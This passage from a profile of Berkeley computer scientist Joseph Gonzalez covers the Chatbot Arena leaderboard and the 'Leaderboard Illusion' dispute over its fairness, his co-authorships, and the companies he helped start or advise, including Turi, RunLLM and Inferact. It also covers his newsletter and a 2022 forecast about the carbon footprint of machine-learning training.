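probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong chatbot counts for more than a win over a weak one. The website then converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

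By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. It has since grown into a company, LMArena, with its website now at arena.ai. Lightspeed, which calls the company Arena Intelligence, names Stoica as its partner there and does not connect Gonzalez with the company. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the leaderboard as a widely cited measure of LLM quality and uses the votes to study whether people have become harder to please.

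The votes measure preference, and people may prefer an answer because it sounds friendly or looks well organised. Gonzalez discussed this in December 2024 with Lukas Biewald, host of the podcast Gradient Dissent. The notes to the episode, *Evaluating LLMs with Chatbot Arena and Joseph E. Gonzalez*, describe "vibes-based evaluation" as looking at the style and tone of a response as well as its accuracy. There is a good case for judging tone, since it is part of what makes a chatbot useful. But a company can raise its score by improving tone alone, and a confident wrong answer may win votes from people who cannot spot the mistake.

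### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

The most serious criticism was that the site treated some companies better than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

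This matters because every score depends partly on luck. If a company enters 27 equally good versions, one will probably score higher than the rest by chance, and that score will overstate its quality. Some versions may also please Arena's voters more without being more useful elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received 29.7%. Companies can train their models on this data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

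LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called several of these claims wrong. The company said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrank to nothing as new votes came in. On the chess-like scale, 11 points is the difference between winning 50% and 51.6% of the time.

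Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total and accused the critics of putting the figure at 8.8%. But the critics' figure of about 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding their separate 29.7% for models with downloadable parameters gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena had a stronger objection to the training experiment. The experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

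LMArena is probably also right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But they don't prevent a company from choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. LMArena sees that choice as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, which is only true if Arena's voters want what everyone else wants. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply either.

LMArena was defending its product, and The Decoder pointed out that Cohere, which led the study, makes models that compete on the leaderboard. LMArena said it would mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would also label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not agree to publish every private score, the change the critics wanted most. A small lead on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

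### Who did what

Papers on computer systems usually list the students who did most of the work first and the faculty last. Gonzalez moved down the author lists as he went from postdoctoral researcher to professor. The table includes Alpa, a system that automatically divides the training of a large neural network among many processors.

| System | Lead authors | Gonzalez's place | His role |
|---|---|---|---|
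| GraphX (2014) | Gonzalez | 1st of 6 | Lead author |
| Clipper (2016) | Crankshaw | 5th of 6 | Crankshaw's adviser |
| Alpa (2022) | Zheng | 11th of 12 | Zheng's adviser |
| vLLM (2023) | Kwon, Li | 7th of 9 | One of several senior authors |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Chiang, Zheng | 10th of 11 | Zheng's adviser |
| SGLang (2024) | Zheng | 10th of 12 | Zheng's adviser |
| Jenga (2025) | Zhang | 12th of 13 | One of several senior authors |

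It would be wrong to call Gonzalez the inventor of vLLM or Chatbot Arena. His CV does not list Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li or Wei-Lin Chiang among his doctoral students, although it does list Zheng, who worked on both projects. We can't tell from an author list who had an idea or who persuaded the others to drop a bad one, so Gonzalez may have contributed more or less than his place on it suggests.

Stoica is a co-author of all seven systems, far more than any other senior colleague. Gonzalez's other regular collaborators work with him on particular subjects. He has worked on cloud computing and databases with Hellerstein, a collaborator since GraphLab. With Ken Goldberg, a roboticist, he has worked on robots that fold fabric and on FogROS, which lets a robot hand its heavier calculations to computers elsewhere. Gonzalez, Hellerstein and Goldberg also wrote a 2021 paper together on using rented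 cloud computers to plan a robot's movements.

Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher, co-wrote the Chatbot Arena paper. He and Gonzalez have also studied how to divide a limited computing budget among many experiments running at once. Trevor Darrell works on computer vision, and his papers with Gonzalez include one on using written descriptions to direct a vision model's attention to the right part of an image.

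## Which companies has he helped start, and what has he said in public about AI?

Gonzalez has helped start at least three companies: Turi in 2013, Aqueduct (now RunLLM) in 2020 and Inferact, which launched in January 2026. His X profile also lists Letta and Genmo under the label "co-founder/advisor", but he seems to be an adviser rather than a co-founder at both.

### Turi

Turi grew out of GraphLab, an open-source project that Guestrin oversaw at Carnegie Mellon. Guestrin moved to the University of Washington in 2012 and the next year turned the project into a Seattle company, GraphLab Inc., with himself as chief executive. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the company raised $6.75 million in 2013 from two venture firms, Madrona and NEA, and another $18.5 million in January 2015, when it changed its name to Dato. A few weeks later, Datto, a data backup company in Connecticut,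 complained about the new name. After months of deadlock, Dato had to give up the name. The company became Turi in the summer of 2016, shortly before Apple bought it.

The research version of GraphLab was for people willing to write their own vertex-programs. The company's main product, GraphLab Create, was a Python package with ready-made tools for common business problems, such as recommending products, detecting fraud and predicting which customers would leave. It kept tables on disk, so one computer could process more data than fit in memory. This design is fairly consistent with the complaint by McSherry and colleagues that people were using clusters for jobs a laptop could do. Customers who needed more machines could use Turi Distributed, and Turi Predictive Services served the trained models.

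Turi had over 50 employees when Apple bought it. The commonly reported price of $200 million comes from unnamed people whom GeekWire described as close to the deal. If that figure is right, Apple paid about eight times what Turi had raised in its two funding rounds. Apple gave only its standard statement that it buys smaller companies from time to time and generally does not discuss its plans.

In December 2017, Apple released Turi Create, a free Python library descended from GraphLab Create. App developers could use it to train small models, such as photo classifiers, and run them on iPhones. Apple has since archived the project.

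Gonzalez's role in the company is less clear. He lists himself as a co-founder from May 2013 to July 2016 and gives no other title. The company was in Seattle and he was in Berkeley. GeekWire's report of the sale names Guestrin as the founder and does not mention Gonzalez. Gonzalez writes that he co-founded Turi "based on his thesis work", which is accurate but incomplete, because the product drew at least as much on software whose papers Low had led.

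### From Aqueduct to RunLLM

Gonzalez started Aqueduct in November 2020 with former Berkeley students. Vikram Sreekanti is its chief executive and Chenggang Wu its chief technology officer.

The founders already knew each other's research. Sreekanti and Gonzalez had helped write a 2021 article on serverless computing, in which a programmer hands over a piece of code and the cloud provider decides how many machines to run it on. Wu had worked with Gonzalez on the paper about using serverless computing to plan robots' movements. Aqueduct's first product, which applied this way of thinking to machine learning, was open-source software that let data scientists run their trained models on a company's cloud machines without becoming experts in those machines. Gonzalez was vice-president of product.

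By 2024 the company had changed its name to RunLLM and was selling a different product, an assistant that answers technical questions about other companies' software. If a programmer asks why a database won't connect, for example, the assistant searches the documentation for relevant passages and uses an LLM to write an answer from them. RunLLM promises that the assistant gives verifiable answers with citations and indicates when it cannot answer. Customers have put it on their documentation sites, in chat channels and in the software their support staff use.

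RunLLM's customers praise it warmly. Arize AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, reported that RunLLM had cut the time it took to resolve problems by more than 25%. Staff at another company tried as a group to make it invent an answer and failed. But these accounts are not controlled tests, and RunLLM chose the quotations for its own website. Some of the customers also have close ties to the Sky Computing Lab: SkyPilot came out of the lab, and Stoica co-founded Databricks.

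The third product investigates software outages. When an online service fails, its engineers have to search through error logs, performance charts and recent code changes to find the cause. RunLLM now sells an AI agent (an LLM that can take a series of actions by itself) to do much of that searching. The company's hiring also reflects the change, as its executive in charge of customers and sales came from Lightstep, which made software for monitoring other software.

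The second change of direction was smaller than the first. Answering a support question and diagnosing an outage both require finding an explanation in a mass of technical records, so RunLLM could probably reuse much of what it had built. The change also fits the founders' published views on strategy, since an agent that investigates outages is a narrower product than a general assistant. In "Depth over breadth", a newsletter post from spring 2026, Sreekanti and Gonzalez returned to their earlier argument that AI products built for a particular field would have an advantage over broader ones.

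In May 2026 RunLLM still listed Gonzalez as co-founder and chief AI officer. Hellerstein sat on its board, along with Sreekanti and Satish Dharmaraj of the venture firm Redpoint.

### Inferact

Inferact started with far more money than the other companies. It launched in January 2026 to build a business on vLLM, the serving software from the Sky Computing Lab, and raised $150 million in its first round at a valuation of $800 million. The round was about six times what Turi raised in 2013 and 2015 combined, and the valuation was four times Turi's reported sale price.

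Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the case for the company in *Inferact Launched*, a launch post that Gonzalez signed. They argue that serving models is getting harder because companies keep releasing models with new internal designs, chipmakers keep releasing new processors, and somebody has to make each model run well on each chip. By their count, vLLM supports more than 500 model designs and more than 200 types of processor. That makes at least 100,000 possible pairs, though nobody would want most of them. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round with Lightspeed, made the same point in *Investing in Inferact*.

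Mo and colleagues also expect serving to take up most of the computing that AI uses. Models now often generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer. Serving also includes work that no customer is waiting for. Developers run models to produce training data for other models, and some training methods require a model to generate many answers and learn from the ones that score well.

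It is less clear how Inferact will make money. According to the post, running an advanced model should become as simple as setting up an online database, which SiliconANGLE read as a hint at a paid version that Inferact would run for customers. A job advertisement mentioned tools for monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery. The founders promised that vLLM would stay open and that their improvements would "flow back to the community". Companies of this kind are always somewhat tempted to keep the best features for paying customers. They usually resist by giving the software away and charging to run it, which seems to be roughly Inferact's plan.

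Gonzalez is a founding member of Inferact, but he does not appear to run it. The launch post names him and Stoica after four other people and then refers to "the rest of founding members". Lightspeed's *Inferact* lists only those four as the company's leaders: Simon Mo as chief executive, Woosuk Kwon as chief technology officer, Kaichao You as chief scientist and Roger Wang as a co-founder. Andreessen Horowitz names the same four. SiliconANGLE mentions Stoica as part of the founding team and leaves Gonzalez out.

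Several of the smaller investors have ties to the founders' other ventures. They include the investment arm of Databricks, the UC Berkeley Chancellor's Fund and Redpoint, whose managing director is on RunLLM's board. Such ties are common in Silicon Valley, but they make the list of backers weaker evidence of outside confidence.

### Letta and Genmo

Letta sells tools for building AI agents that remember earlier conversations. Charles Packer and Sarah Wooders founded it based on MemGPT, a system they had developed at Berkeley with Gonzalez, Stoica and others and described in a 2023 paper.

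An LLM can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so in a long enough conversation it can no longer see the beginning. MemGPT addresses this with an idea from operating systems, as vLLM does. It treats the text the model can currently read as a computer's working memory, and an outside database as its disk. The model can issue commands to save a fact to the database, correct it, or search for it later. When space is running out, the software warns the model, which can save whatever matters before a summary replaces the oldest messages.

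In one test, the researchers asked questions that required a detail from an earlier conversation. GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5%. The comparison slightly favored MemGPT, which could search the full text of the earlier conversations, while GPT-4 alone saw only a summary. But many chatbots at the time had to rely on such summaries.

Packer and Wooders launched the company in September 2024 with $10 million. Gonzalez was the last author of the MemGPT paper and had co-written another paper with Packer in 2021. This suggests that he was an adviser rather than a founder, but does not prove it.

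Paras Jain and Ajay Jain, both from Berkeley, founded Genmo, which makes models that generate video. Paras Jain was the second author of POET, a system from Gonzalez's group for training models on tiny devices. In October 2024, Genmo released Mochi 1, a video model with ten billion parameters that anyone could download. The announcement listed Gonzalez as one of the company's advisers, along with Stoica and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel.

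### The AI Frontier

Most of what Gonzalez writes for a general audience appears in The AI Frontier, a free weekly newsletter that he and Sreekanti publish on Substack. They describe it as combining lessons from building RunLLM with AI research at Berkeley, according to Reletter's directory entry, *The AI Frontier*. The lessons from RunLLM seem to get more space, since the posts are mostly about what AI companies should build and who will make money from it.

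Two early posts in the newsletter, then called Generating Conversation, were about the AI market. "OpenAI is too cheap to beat" (October 2023) argued that a company running its own customised open model would struggle to match OpenAI's prices, because OpenAI spread its costs over so many customers. "You can't build a moat with AI" (2024) argued that a startup gains no lasting advantage from using a good LLM, since its competitors can use the same one, but that its data can set it apart. Together, the arguments suit a company like RunLLM, which gets its value from its customers' documentation. The first has held up less well. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since 2023, and many companies now use them because they are cheap, partly thanks to serving software such as vLLM.

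By the following year the two were writing about agents and how people would work with them. The newsletter's front page from September 2025, Sreekanti and Gonzalez (2025), *The AI Frontier*, lists "Slack is the future of agentic work", dated 14 August. They claim that people will deal with AI agents in the chat program they already use with colleagues. This may well be right, but RunLLM sells an assistant that works in Slack, so they had an interest in its being right. Two weeks later they wrote about where the companies that make models were heading, and on 4 September they contrasted "AI artists" with "AI engineers" as two emerging types of people who build complex applications.

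They do not always write together. Sreekanti alone wrote a post on 7 August about whether the quality of AI matters. They also don't seem to take their forecasts too seriously, as they billed "A theory of the AI market", from late September 2025, as "Dangerous (but fun!) predictions".

The posts from spring 2026 give more advice to people starting companies. "Build opinionated agents" applies to agents the idea that a startup's product should embody a definite view of how to do a job, so that customers can see what the company stands for and how it differs from others. The advice is sensible but hardly controversial, as Sreekanti and Gonzalez themselves say of the general principle. "Agents, knowledge debt, and asynchronous work" builds on another writer's suggestion that learning something new creates technical debt, the programmers' term for work that will need redoing later. Once a team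 knows a better way to build its product, the existing version starts to look like a liability.

"The Inference Economy", also from spring 2026, starts with the trillion-dollar spending on data centres and the arguments about their power and water use. Gonzalez had made a much more specific prediction on that subject four years earlier.

### The carbon forecast

In 2022 Gonzalez was the second author of "The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink". The first author was David Patterson, a computer architect who had retired from Berkeley and joined Google, where most of the other co-authors also worked. The paper was partly a reply to a 2019 estimate of the emissions from one automated search for a better model design. Patterson and his colleagues said the estimate was 88 times too high.

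They recommended four practices: choose a more efficient model, train it on processors designed for machine learning, use a large cloud data centre instead of a typical company's own, and pick a location with clean electricity. The savings multiply. For a language model of 2017 and a more efficient successor four years later, they calculated:

- about 4 times less energy from the better model
- about 14 times less from the better processors
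- about 1.4 times less from the better data centre
- about 9 times less carbon for each unit of energy, from the cleaner location

The first three together cut energy use by a factor of about 80, and adding the fourth cuts emissions by a factor of roughly 750. Machine learning's share of Google's energy use had also held steady at under 15% for three years. The authors argued that if everyone followed the same practices, total emissions from training could level off and then fall within the decade.

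The arithmetic was correct for a fixed task, but developers used the efficiency gains to train bigger models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 produced an estimated 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meta put the figure for the largest version of Llama 3.1, in 2024, at 8,930 tonnes, about 16 times as much, before counting its purchases of renewable energy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, about three years of growth would cancel out a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The steady share at Google was also less reassuring than it sounded, because the company's total energy use was rising.

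Electricity use across the whole industry is also projected to rise. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals are not enough to test the paper's forecast, because they include serving and a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. There is little sign of a plateau so far, though the forecast runs to 2030 and depended on the whole field adopting the four practices.

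Even if training emissions fall, they may now matter less than emissions from serving trained models. Patterson, Gonzalez and their colleagues reported that serving already took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning. By the time Gonzalez signed Inferact's launch post, he was helping to raise money on the expectation that serving would dominate everywhere.
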